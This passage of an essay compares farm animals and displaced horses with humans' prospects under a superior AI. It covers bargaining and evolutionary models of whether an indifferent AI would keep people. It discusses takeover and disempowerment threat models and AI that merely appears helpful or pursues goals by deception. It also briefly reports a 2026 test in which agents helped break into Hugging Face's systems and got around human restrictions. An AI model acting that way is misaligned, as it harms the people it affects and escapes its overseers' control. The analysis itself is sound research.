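Butler wrote that there could be "no doubt" that people's use of meat had made animals happier on balance. He gave no reason, but others have argued that farm animals benefit from people eating meat because they would not otherwise exist. The English critic Leslie Stephen, for example, wrote in *Social Rights and Duties* (1896) that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon."

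Henry Salt, an English campaigner for animals, called this "the logic of the larder" and replied to it in *The Humanities of Diet* (1914). He joked that, by Stephen's reasoning, the person with the fullest larder loves animals most. Salt argued that someone already alive may be glad to have been born, but nothing can be good or bad for a being that does not exist. A pig that is never bred has no interests and loses nothing, so a farmer who breeds one does it no favour and cannot use its life to justify its slaughter.

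Salt's reply is awkward because it also rules out one objection to breeding an animal for a life of agony. If existing cannot be better for an animal than never existing, it cannot be worse either, so nobody could say the animal would be better off unborn. The philosopher Peter Singer used Salt's reasoning in the first edition of *Animal Liberation* (1975), but wrote in the second (1990) that he was no longer sure of it. A defender of Salt can say that the agony is bad for the animal once it exists, without comparing it with anything. But then a happy life is also good for the animal once it exists, and Stephen's supporters can ask why that shouldn't count in favour of creating it.

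Suppose they are right, and existing can be a benefit. Everything then depends on whether the life is worth living, meaning that it contains more good than bad for the animal itself. If *n* animals have an average lifetime balance of *w*:

total benefit = *n* × *w*

When *w* is positive, Stephen has a point, and a world of vegetarians would have far fewer contented pigs. That still wouldn't justify treating the pigs however people like. Parents give their children life, but that doesn't entitle them to mistreat or kill them. A farmer could also usually have given the same hen more room, so the choice is rarely between a bad life for an animal and no life at all.

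Breeding is harder to judge. A lame broiler could not have been born to a slower-growing strain with sound legs, because that chicken would have been a different individual. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Someone who objects to the strain but grants that its birds have lives worth living has to say that it is wrong to create birds with bad legs when one could create others with good legs instead, even though no particular bird is worse off.

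When *w* is negative, every extra animal adds to the harm. In that case, pigs have a stronger interest than anyone in people giving up bacon, and the growth in slaughter in 2024 increased the harm.

People who know farming well disagree about which farm animals have lives worth living. In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk suggested that beef cattle and meat chickens (broilers) probably do, while caged hens and crated sows do not. Many animal advocates would say that broilers do not either. Whether farm animals' lives are worth living overall depends mostly on broilers, because slaughterhouses kill about 240 chickens for each head of cattle. The case that life is not worth living looks strongest for crated sows and for the hungry parents of broilers, whose main hardships last for much of their lives.

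Salt's reply applies more easily to people facing a superior AI than to pigs. Those people would already exist, so the AI could not claim to have benefited them by creating them. They would gain or lose only by how it treated them, however many more humans it bred.

### Harari on numbers and suffering

In *Sapiens*, Harari grants that domesticated cattle and chickens are an evolutionary success, but calls them some of the most miserable creatures that have ever lived. He suggests that a wild rhinoceros from a nearly extinct species is probably more content than a calf that spends its short life in a small box. His claim about the most miserable creatures goes beyond what anyone has measured, but his main point, that the calf gains nothing from belonging to a numerous species, holds whether or not its life is worth living.

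Faster growth in broilers increased both their numbers and some of their suffering. It made chicken cheap, and Americans went from eating about 9 kg each in 1950 to 39 kg in 2005. It also left many of the birds lame and their parents hungry. But better treatment does not always mean far fewer animals. The leaked EU draft estimates that its reforms would raise egg prices by about half a percent, which is unlikely to reduce the number of hens by much.

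## How few species were taken in, and what happened when their work ended

Cattle, pigs and chickens are among the few species that people chose to keep. Step 3 of the argument from domestication treats their history as a guide to doing well under a dominant agent, but most large animals have lived alongside humans without becoming livestock. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond counted 148 species of wild land mammals that weigh more than 45 kg on average and live wholly or partly on plants. By 1900 people had domesticated 14 of them, or about 9 percent.

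### Fourteen species out of 148

Five of the 14 have spread around the world: cattle, sheep, goats, pigs and horses. Rutgers 4-H, an American youth programme, lists the others: two kinds of camel, the llama and alpaca (which Diamond counts as one), the donkey, reindeer, water buffalo, yak, Bali cattle and mithan. Thirteen of the 14 came from Eurasia and North Africa, where Diamond found 72 candidates. People in Africa south of the Sahara domesticated none of the 51 candidates there.

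Diamond argued that few species were domesticated because most are unsuitable. Live Science's *Why Can't All Animals Be Domesticated?* describes his six criteria: the animal must be cheap to feed, grow quickly, breed in captivity, have a manageable temper, not panic easily, and have a social order in which a human can take the leader's place. In his view, failing any one of these rules a species out. Elephants grow too slowly, zebras bite, and gazelles bolt into fences.

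One weakness of this account is that Diamond worked backwards from animals whose temperaments domestication had already changed. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, was large and fierce, and if cattle did not exist, it might well have been judged too bad-tempered to domesticate. The Siberian foxes also show that selection can make animals calmer within a few generations. Penn Museum's *Wild Animals Ain't So Wild* argues that animals are only as wild as they need to be to survive, and that domesticating them is not so difficult. Washington University in St. Louis' *The story of animal domestication retold* describes a review of large plant-eaters which found that deliberate breeding and isolation from wild herds mattered less than researchers had thought. If so, willingness to breed in captivity probably mattered less too.

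Diamond replied to the first objection that African herders readily took up cattle and sheep once these arrived from elsewhere, so they had no aversion to keeping animals. He added that modern attempts to domesticate eland, moose and zebra have had little success. This is fair evidence that some species are harder to domesticate than others, but it doesn't show that exactly 134 were impossible to domesticate. The figure of 14 also depends on the definition of domestication. Lord and colleagues, for instance, would leave out the horse.

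Diamond's 148 species exclude the mammoths, ground sloths and other large mammals that had died out by the end of the last Ice Age, so less than 9 percent of all the large species humans met became livestock. Some undomesticated species, such as white-tailed deer, have done well, but they are not typical. A 2015 review by William Ripple and colleagues found that about 60 percent of the 74 largest wild plant-eaters, those weighing 100 kg or more, were at risk of extinction.

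### The error of looking only at survivors

Anyone who studies only cattle, sheep and chickens will find that every one of them was useful to people. This doesn't show that being useful made a species likely to do well, because useful species that died out are missing from the sample. A fair test needs all four of these groups:

| | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Useful to people | Kept: cattle, sheep, chickens | Hunted down: Steller's sea cow |
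| Not useful to people | Tolerated: city pigeons, and house sparrows until their decline | Displaced: orangutans |

Even if every species humans kept was useful, that wouldn't by itself show that usefulness improves a species' chances. Suppose, using invented figures, that humans find 40 species useful, keep 10 and hunt the other 30 to extinction. They have no use for another 60 species, of which they tolerate 15 and displace 45. All 10 kept species are useful, but a quarter of each group was kept or tolerated, so usefulness made no difference in this example.

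Nobody has reliable numbers for the four groups. Even individual cases, such as North America's Ice Age horses, can be hard to classify. The farming website Engormix describes a skeleton that Brian Kooyman and Len Hills found in southern Alberta, with smashed vertebrae and what looked like butchery marks. Spearheads found nearby carried traces of horse protein. Kooyman and Hills suggested that hunters may have wiped the species out, but the zoologist Dale Guthrie argues that North American horses were already in steep decline long before people arrived.

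Steller's sea cow, a huge, slow marine mammal, is a clearer case. Europeans first described it in 1741, and hunters had apparently eaten the last one by 1768.

Step 3 is only the claim that usefulness is one way to do well, and the example of cattle is enough to establish it. The four groups matter when someone argues that humans would probably do well by being useful to a superior AI. That argument depends on the success rate, which can't be calculated from the survivors alone.

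### Donkeys and the price of their skin

Donkeys carry water, crops and goods for some of the world's poorest households, but they are also killed for their hides, which supply the gelatin in ejiao, a traditional Chinese tonic. The economist Lauren Johnston, interviewed in allAfrica's *China Imports Millions of Donkey Hides From Africa Every Year* (2026), says ejiao was a handmade luxury for a small elite for most of its history. Tens of millions of Chinese women now take it, and manufacturers also put it in cakes, drinks and cosmetics.

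Johnston estimates that the industry needs 4 to 5 million donkey hides a year, and a single hide can sell for more than $400 in China. China's own donkeys fell from about 11 million in 1990 to under 2 million in 2021, partly because farmers bought machines. Buyers therefore turned to Africa, which has about two thirds of the world's donkeys. *The 'voracious, clandestine' donkey skin trade* (Wheeler and Goodrum, 2026), a campaigning article, reports that many of the animals killed are stolen.

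A little arithmetic shows how heavy this demand is. If *N* is the number of donkeys, *g* their yearly rate of natural increase and *H* the number killed for hides, then:

next year's donkeys = *N* × (1 + *g*) − *H*

With about 50 million donkeys in the world and 4.5 million killed a year, numbers hold steady only if *g* is at least 9 percent. Growth that fast is possible in good conditions, since wild horses and burros on American public land can double in five years, or about 15 percent a year. But a female donkey carries a single foal for about a year, and working animals in poor villages are unlikely to breed that fast. Traders also take more donkeys from some places than others, so they could empty one district while the world total barely moved. Stuart Norris and colleagues reviewed FAO figures in 2021 and found the world total still rising by about 1 percent a year.

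In February 2024 the African Union agreed to a 15-year moratorium on slaughtering donkeys for their skins. Each member state has to write the moratorium into its own law, and Johnston says progress has been far from enough. Earlier national limits moved the trade instead of ending it. When South Africa restricted exports, for example, hides went out through Lesotho, where slaughterhouses have lower standards.

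Buyers are also finding new sources. ChinaFile's *Is Donkey Business Worth It for Pakistan?* (2025) describes a Friday market in Quetta where these buyers now compete with donkey-cart drivers for animals. Hussain (2026) reports in *Pakistan's First Donkey By-Products Shipment Reaches South China* that the country's first commercial shipment of donkey products cleared customs in southern China on 15 July 2026.

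People also want cattle for their bodies, but farmers make a living by breeding replacements. Neither Tanzania nor the ejiao companies have managed to breed enough donkeys. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that even an owner who controls every animal can make more money by selling them all and investing the proceeds, if the herd grows by 5 percent a year while other investments earn 8 percent. Humans breed more slowly than donkeys, so a superior AI that wanted something from human bodies would have the same reason to use them up.

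### The American horse, 1840 to 1960

Steam power increased the demand for horses at first. *Learning more from horse employment history* recounts that 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one three years after the railway opened. But trains brought far more people and goods to the stations, and horses had to carry them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, the number of horses and mules increased sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million.

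The table combines counts from Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007) with estimates of pulling power from Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001).

| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24.0 | Negligible |
| 1920 | 25.2 | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 97% |

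Kilby presents these figures as national totals, but they closely match government counts of farm animals, so they probably leave out horses in cities and mines. Olmstead and Rhode put the farm peak at 26.7 million in 1918. Another 3.45 million horses were off farms in 1910, and their numbers fell first, to 2.13 million by 1920 and about 380,000 by 1925.

On farms the change took longer because early tractors could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops. Tractors also made the remaining horses cheaper to keep for a while, because each horse they replaced left more hay for the others. The Farmall tractor, introduced in 1924, could both plough and weed, and rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, made tractors better at hauling. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed horses for any task.

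### Fewer foals, then dog food

Much of the fall came about because breeders stopped producing horses. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one:

*q* = price of a mature horse / cost of rearing a colt

When *q* is below 1, buying a horse costs less than raising one. (Economists use a similar ratio, Tobin's *q*, for factories and machines.) Adjusted for inflation, horse prices in 1925 were less than half their 1915 level, and the breeding rate fell sharply along with *q*. Relatively few people decided whether to breed horses, because owners had castrated most males and only 1.5 percent of farms kept a stallion in 1920.

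The speed of the decline fits this account. If horses live for about 20 years, roughly 5 percent of a stable population die each year. The number of horses on farms fell by about 3 percent a year between 1920 and 1940, which a shortage of foals could explain without any extra killing. It then fell by about 6 percent a year in the 1940s and 9 percent in the 1950s. By then the remaining horses were older, and slaughterhouses were taking many more of them.

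Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, compared yearly slaughter with the fall in numbers. In 1940, federally inspected plants killed 19,000 horses and mules for animal food, equal to 6 percent of that year's fall. In 1952 they killed 357,000, or 40 percent of the fall, mostly for dog and cat food. These percentages overstate slaughter's share of deaths, because more animals died each year than the population fell by. But the figures also leave out uninspected plants and all the years before 1940, and a company in Illinois had been canning horse meat for dogs since the 1920s. City horses are harder to account for, because their numbers fell by more than four fifths in five years. That was too fast for old age alone, so owners must have sold many to farms or for slaughter.

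Olmstead and Rhode think affection slowed the decline, since many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, though they usually did not replace them.

### Recovery as a leisure animal

Horse numbers grew after about 1960 because people enjoy riding and keeping them. The American Horse Council, a lobbying group, estimated 9.2 million in 2003, about a third of the peak number. Kilby thinks that is the best available figure, although a government survey four years earlier had found only 5.3 million. Some of the increase has since been lost. USDA figures show a 10 percent fall in horses and ponies on farms between 2007 and 2012, and the Council's estimate for 2023 was about 6.6 million.

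Affection also saved the wild horses of the American West, descendants of escaped and released stock. People could round them up for pet food until the 1960s. Congress protected them in 1971, but the government still removes animals to prevent overgrazing, and since 2004 it has been able to sell those that nobody adopts.

### Mules and oxen

Mules found no such new use. They are almost always sterile, so their numbers depend on people choosing to mate donkeys with horses. A 1944 newspaper report, *Less Horses*, put their peak at 5.9 million in 1925, ten years after the peak for horses, and the number remaining at 3.6 million. By 1959 the government had stopped counting draught mules in North Carolina, according to NC ANCHOR. In 2012 American farms had fewer than 300,000 mules, burros and donkeys combined.

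Oxen are cattle trained to pull, and people still had other uses for cattle when tractors arrived. In India, the number of male cattle fell by 30 percent between the livestock censuses of 2012 and 2019, to 47 million, while the number of females rose by 18 percent, to 145 million, so the total hardly changed. Farmers still wanted milk but had less need for bullocks to pull ploughs and carts. Most Indian states restrict the slaughter of cattle, so owners turn many unwanted animals loose, and the 2019 census counted about 5 million strays. Some farmers now pay for semen sorted so that nearly all the calves are female.

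India's cattle therefore look secure as a species, even though people now have much less use for the males. Similarly, if a superior AI still needed some humans, it could have much less use for the others.

### From horses to human workers

The economist Wassily Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, pointed out a flaw in the usual measure of productivity, output per worker. If the harvest stays the same while tractors replace horses, the harvest per horse rises every year until no horses are left. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't show that workers' jobs are safe. Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that the human role in production would shrink as the role of farm horses had.

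So far this has not happened to workers in general. Leontief's critics say he underestimated how readily new technology creates jobs. But *Learning more from horse employment history* points out that technology created jobs for horses too, until engines could do nearly all the work horses did.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared horses to human workers in a future where people can copy digital workers cheaply. Carriages and ploughs had made horses more productive, he wrote, but cars and tractors replaced them, and owners sold many of the surplus animals to meatpackers. His figure of 2 million horses left in the United States by the early 1950s is too low, since farms still had 4.3 million horses and mules in 1955. He also noted an important difference between humans and horses, which is that humans own capital. People with investments could grow extremely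 rich while wages fell below the cost of staying alive.

### Property, votes and retraining

Brynjolfsson and McAfee develop the economists' reply in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), arguing that people will still want teachers, coaches and bartenders to be human. If human labour loses its value anyway, people can live on income from capital, vote for policies that share it, or revolt. They write that Leontief missed important differences between humans and horses, but he had made part of their case himself in 1979, when he wrote that "human beings are not horses; they can reason" and that they can vote.

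Retraining helps people only if some job remains that pays enough to live on. Other defenders of human work cite the ability to retrain as a difference between people and horses, but that difference is smaller than it looks, because owners moved horses into new work throughout the nineteenth century.

Some economists think there will always be useful work for people, because of comparative advantage. Even a worker who is worse at everything should do the job at which they are least bad. *Learning more from horse employment history* tests this with an invented farm. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or move 5 ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs an acre, it frees the tractor for a fifth of a day, long enough to move another 10 ton-miles. The farmer gains by keeping the horse only if:

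earnings from 10 ton-miles > daily cost of keeping the horse

The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, but its work may still be worth less than its upkeep. Reducing that upkeep might not keep it in work. Hay prices halved between 1910 and 1930, but the number of working horses kept falling.

Property is a more serious difference, although people hold it very unequally. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite an estimate that the richest 1 percent owned 48 percent of the world's wealth in 2014. They suggest a dividend on robots, modelled on Alaska's yearly payment to residents from its oil fund. This could work well if AI remained a tool that people owned and governed. But a superior AI that was also a dominant agent could decide whether to respect human property. Native Americans could reason and bargain, and they held land under treaties, yet they lost about two thirds of it between 1887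 and 1934, largely through a policy Congress adopted. Votes and revolts have the same weakness, because they protect people only if the dominant party has to accept the result or fears resistance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, compare humans with horses in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say some horses survived because they stayed useful and others because people happened to love them. They don't expect humans to stay useful to a superintelligent AI, which could find more efficient uses for the matter and energy that people need. Human survival would then depend on whether the AI cared about humans, which they think is unlikely if companies rush to build it. They add that if the human population fell as far as the horse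 population did, by more than 80 percent from its peak, it would be the worst event in human history.

They also describe the horse's decline as a massive upsurge in death, which the farm figures before 1940 do not show. The difference between more deaths and fewer births matters because human parents decide for themselves whether to have children. An AI that stopped needing workers would not reduce births as horse breeders did, unless it also controlled human reproduction or left people too poor to raise families. It would instead have to keep supporting people it did not need, leave them the means to support themselves, or let them die.

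Yudkowsky and Soares add that horses would have declined further if people could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more loving. People still ride horses for pleasure despite having motorcycles, but motorcycles offer little of the companionship that a good artificial horse would.

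## Would a superior AI need humans, or leave them alone?

Comparative advantage did not keep farm horses in work, but it might help humans more beside AI that outperformed them at everything. Two parties can both gain from trade, even when one makes every good faster, if each concentrates on the goods it can make by giving up less of other goods than its partner would.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) explains comparative advantage with two imaginary countries, then argues that it won't protect humans. Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does, and each country needs 30 of each.

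| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both get what they need with less work because they differ in how many buns they could make in the time they take to make a hot dog. Freedonia could make 2.25 and Sylvania only 1.5. They swap 2 buns for each hot dog, so Freedonia gives up fewer buns than it could make in the time it saves, and Sylvania gets more than it could make in the time it spends.

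### Smith's case for human jobs

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may one day do every task better than people. He thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that most people would still have well-paid jobs, many much like today's.

His reason is that computing will always be limited. In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in that hour. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, the total is $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, the total is $1,000 plus the value of the human's next-best work, which is less than $200. So the human keeps the job, even though the AI would produce five times as much value doing it.

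Technologists told Smith he was underestimating how cheap computing would become. He answered that cheap AI would make society richer, and a richer society would find more valuable uses for it. As long as somebody has to choose where to use AI, some work will be worth leaving to people.

That reply accounts for why people would have something to do, but not for what they would earn. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that the principle implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. Smith himself cites a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages fall suddenly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last human task. From then on, nobody has a reason to pay a person more than it costs to have AI do the same work, so people would earn a good living only if computing stayed expensive.

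### When energy can become more computing

Smith makes an important exception for energy, because both people and AI use it, whereas human brains don't use computer chips. If the owners of AI could turn extra energy directly into extra computing, they might bid up energy prices until people could not afford fuel, electricity or food. Smith writes that it could then make economic sense "to starve human beings in order to generate more and more ...".

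This can happen even though comparative advantage still holds. Suppose, using invented figures, that a person does work worth $20 a day and uses land and energy from which an AI could produce $50 a day. While the person is there, trading with them is better than ignoring them. But whoever controls the land and energy gains $30 a day by taking them from the person and giving them to the AI. Yudkowsky makes the same objection in general terms when he argues that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes that both workers continue to exist.

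Smith doubts that energy will be the only limit. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making computing expensive. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. When he republished the essay in 2026, he added that it could be read as a case for limiting data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy people need.

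This makes Smith's argument strongest for AI that people still own and govern. He says the argument assumes human ownership, and one of his worries is AI that demands to own its means of production. A limit on data centres, like property rights, would protect people only if AI had to respect it.

### Institutions that rely on people

In *Gradual disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to whole societies. They argue that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without human work and thought. A government that needs people to pay taxes and staff its offices has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI takes over that work, the government loses that reason, even if no official or machine means harm.

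Countries that depend on oil revenue provide some evidence for this. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) supports the idea by citing research that states which rely little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. Norway is one exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that people set up while they are needed can outlast the need. But Norway's officials are Norwegians who live under its laws, and an AI administration would have no such stake in those laws.

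### How much an AI would pay for human help

Mohseni asks when humans and AI can both gain from dealing with each other if the AI does not care about humans at all. In the model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI uses its share to pursue some goal, and Mohseni calls the result its goal output. The AI's independence is the fraction of that output it could still produce without human help, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).

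Humans are better off than before AI only if they end up with enough resources. AI makes resources more productive, so they can manage with less than they once had. If each unit is *s* times as productive in human hands, then:

share humans need = 1/*s*

With *s* = 5, humans need 20 percent. Suppose also that it takes 10 percent to keep human labour, institutions and infrastructure going at all. An AI that cares only about its own goal will never pay more for human help than it would lose without it:

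most the AI would give = 1 − independence

| AI's independence | Most it would give | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | Both sides can gain |
| 0.75 | 25% | Both sides can gain |
| 0.85 | 15% | The AI still gains from human labour, but people live worse than before AI |
| 0.95 | 5% | Too little to keep human labour going, so no exchange |
| 1.00 | 0% | The AI has no reason to give anything |

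Exchange can therefore serve both sides only while the AI's independence is below 0.8. This condition depends on how much the AI still needs people, not on how powerful it is. If an AI becomes a thousand times more capable, its output grows a thousandfold both with and without human help, so the fraction it would lose without that help stays the same.

Even below 0.8, a good outcome is possible but not assured. If the AI is much the stronger bargainer and people could not get more by refusing, it will offer them only the 10 percent that keeps them working, which is half what they need. This is true even when the AI's independence is zero. Mohseni solved the model for about 16,000 combinations of values. A deal that would benefit both sides existed in 62 percent of them, but the two sides reached one in only 37 percent. Those figures depend on the range of values tested and are not probabilities.

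Competition can raise or lower what humans get for their help. Several AIs bidding for it would raise the human share, though never above what the help is worth. But if an AI can buy the same help from several groups of people, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would by refusing. In one worked case, 5 percent of the population controls the computing that the AI depends on. That group stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92, while everyone else becomes worse off at a much lower level. This gap results from assuming that everyone else bargains from a weaker position, which seems fair for most people.

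Once the AI is fully independent, humans' only remaining leverage is the damage they could do. In the example, they would have to be able to destroy more than 20 percent of the AI's output if talks failed. If they could destroy exactly 20 percent and the AI's output then grew tenfold, the same damage would amount to only 2 percent, and the AI would lose less by fighting than by giving people what they need. Mohseni adds that a truce based on this threat is not a mutualism, because the AI would be better off without humans.

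### The assumption that AI goals have no limit

Mohseni assumes, but does not derive, that as AI becomes more capable, it needs humans less and bargains harder, humans lose more if talks fail, and the damage humans can do shrinks relative to what the AI produces. Mohseni also assumes that the AI has a use for every unit of resources, so anything left to people is a loss to it.

The most important assumption is that the AI's goals are insatiable. By this Mohseni means that as AI grows more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth more and more to it, without limit, compared with what the same unit is worth to people. This determines how much an independent AI would have to care about humans to leave them as well off as before. If *a* is the weight it gives to human wellbeing, from 0 to 1, and *k* is its output per unit of resources, the requirement for an AI with all the bargaining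 power is:

*a* = *k* / (*k* + *s*/2.718)

With *s* = 5, the required weight is 0.35 when *k* is 1, 0.84 when *k* is 10 and 0.98 when *k* is 100. The exact numbers depend on the units, but the weight rises towards 1 whatever units are used. An AI that cared a good deal about people, but not overwhelmingly, would eventually find their resources too valuable to leave alone.

This result depends on the assumption that the AI's goals are insatiable. In the same 16,000 combinations, 42 percent required a weight of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's output grew with its capability, compared with none when that value did not grow. The usual argument for the assumption is that more resources make nearly any open-ended goal easier to achieve. That seems right, but AI may not have open-ended goals, and developers have some influence over whether it does.

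One objection to Mohseni's argument is that very unequal partnerships do last in nature. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own, and cells have kept them for well over a billion years. Mohseni replies that the weaker partner survives either because the stronger one still needs it or because the stronger one controls its reproduction. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work.

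Another objection is that economic growth will make humans cheap to keep. Mohseni agrees, but says an indifferent AI would still have no reason to keep them. If human productivity grew as fast as AI capability, the required weight would level off below 1, so this objection amounts to doubting that the AI's goals are insatiable.

A third is that an AI with no use for humans could leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that if it took nothing from people, the partnership would end but they would be no worse off than before. But people would lose, even without violence, if the AI outbid them for land, energy and materials.

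The last objection is that laws will protect people, whatever the AI values. Mohseni asks who would enforce those laws once humans had no leverage. Protection would depend on the enforcer's attitude to humans, whether the enforcer is another AI or a small group of people who control the AI. Mohseni therefore recommends binding AI to future terms while humans can still halt its development, because any later agreement would reflect the AI's greater power.

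These replies don't address one weakness of the model. It measures what the AI would get without a deal as if the AI already held all the resources. People today own nearly everything, and an AI would first have to take it from them. The model can represent that difficulty only as damage humans do when talks fail. It therefore fits a world where AI is already dominant better than the transition to one.

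### When selection favours helpful AI

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a partly similar conclusion without relying on bargaining. They begin with Butler's claim that machines would depend on people and therefore treat them kindly, and ask whether natural selection would make it true. Companies copy AI systems, modify them and drop the less successful ones, so some kinds become more common, whether or not any of them wants to reproduce.

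In the model, a lineage is a group of AI copies that share the same software and infrastructure. Each copy either uses some of its resources to help humans or puts everything into making more copies. In normal times, the copies that don't help multiply faster. Occasionally a failure, such as a flaw in the shared software or a loss of power, hits the whole lineage at once. The copies then need repair, and people prefer to repair the ones that have helped them.

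Helping humans works as insurance. A lineage made up entirely of selfish copies grows fastest until the first failure, when nobody restores it and, if it can't restore itself, it dies out. A lineage that mixes helpful and selfish copies grows a little more slowly but survives. If people always recognise which copies helped them, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is:

helpful share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × *R*

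Here *p* is the chance of a failure in each generation of AI, *c* is the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping people, and *R* is the lineage's ability to restore itself divided by people's ability to restore it. (When the result is negative, the share is zero.) If the chance of failure is 2 percent and helping takes 10 percent of a copy's resources, selection favours helping 20 percent of the time when the lineage can't restore itself. That share falls to about 10 percent when *R* is 0.1, and to zero when *R* is about 0.2, which means the lineage can restore itself only about a fifth as well as people can.

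People must also be able to tell helpful copies of the AI from selfish ones. With the same figures and an AI that can't restore itself at all, selection favours helping only if people judge correctly at least about 86 percent of the time. If they repair every copy, the selfish ones get the benefit of repair without helping people.

Lo and Zhao find several ways for the arrangement to break down:

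- A lineage may develop its own repair capacity. Once that gives more protection for the same cost, selection favours dropping help for humans altogether.
- AI numbers may grow until the available human repair is spread too thinly to matter.
- People may stop checking which AI deserves repair, since checking takes effort and everybody shares the benefit.

Direct control does not solve the problem. In one example, people restrict the copying of AI they judge to be selfish, but misjudge a tenth of cases. Penalties that cut copying by 12 to 56 percent favour AI that really helps, but harsher ones favour AI that only appears to help, because people still penalise some honest AI by mistake.

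Even an AI that helps humans somewhat may not help them enough to survive, because selection favours whatever suits the AI lineage. In the model, human numbers never fall to zero if AI can't restore itself at all, because a shrinking human population repairs less of the AI, which then shrinks too. Once AI can grow without people, humans lose that protection, and chance can decide the outcome. In 1,000 simulations that began from the same point and differed only in when failures occurred, humans came out ahead within ten human generations in 52 percent.

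Lo and Zhao say their thresholds are theoretical, not forecasts, because nobody knows the real values. The results also depend on the copies in a lineage choosing independently. If they all acted alike, which is plausible for systems running the same software, selection would generally favour always helping or never helping over a mixture of the two.

### What this does to Butler's promise

In Mohseni's model, an AI's need for human labour, which Butler relied on, makes a good bargain possible, but a strong enough AI gives people only what keeps them working. Farmers treat broilers in much the same way. People rely heavily on chickens for meat, yet most of the birds get little more than production requires.

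In Lo and Zhao's model, machines' dependence on people helps people only if they reward the machines that treat them well. Cattle can't supply the gentler farmer and refuse the harsher one, so human dependence on cattle has never put much pressure on farmers to be kind. People could choose which AI to repair, which puts them in a better position than Butler's livestock if they can judge correctly and are willing to make the effort.

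Both models agree with Butler's own qualification, that the machines would depend entirely on people only until they could reproduce by themselves.

### What AI needs from people now

If all people died today, as Butler imagined happening to the animals of Great Britain, AI would not last long. Robots already carry silicon wafers around chip factories, but people build those factories, mine the raw materials, run power stations and replace failed equipment in data centres. Mohseni names two developments that would end this dependence: AI that can do all human work, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. The second looks much further off. An unattended data centre might keep running for a while, so AI depends on people less over a few days than over ten years, by which time most of its present chips will have worn out or become obsolete.

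Research depends on people much less than it used to, and the two papers are examples. Lo and Zhao used ChatGPT and Claude to check and extend their model, derive several results, search the literature and prepare drafts. They say the idea and framework were theirs alone, and they edited and approved the final text. Mohseni used Claude for similar tasks. Lo and Zhao also report that in September 2026 OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids flow, though people still chose the problem and supplied the computers.

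People also decide which AI systems to fund, copy and switch off, although their control is imperfect. In a 2026 test at OpenAI, about 700 of some 1,200 agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents could get around human restrictions, but they still ran on hardware that people had built and powered.

So Butler's condition still holds for physical work but is weakening for intellectual work. Neither paper quantifies how independent AI is today, and Mohseni recommends tracking that independence alongside capability.

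### Harmless and in the way

An AI that needed nothing from people might still have no reason to hurt them. Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) proposes giving AI systems legal rights, such as the right to own property, so that they can pursue their goals openly instead of by deception. In the discussion under the essay, Barnett argued that as AIs come to dominate the economy, they will find it easier to harm humans but have less reason to. Hunter-gatherers, for example, almost never stand in the way of anyone else's plans today, but if they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a motive to oppose them.

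Barnett recognized that wild animals suggest a worse outcome, since people destroy them by clearing forests without wishing them harm. But in Barnett's view, the human situation differs in three ways. Humans can negotiate, trade and keep agreements. AI systems may adopt a rule against harming weaker parties, because each system could one day be weaker than its successors. And humans could keep up by enhancing themselves, perhaps by copying their minds into computers.

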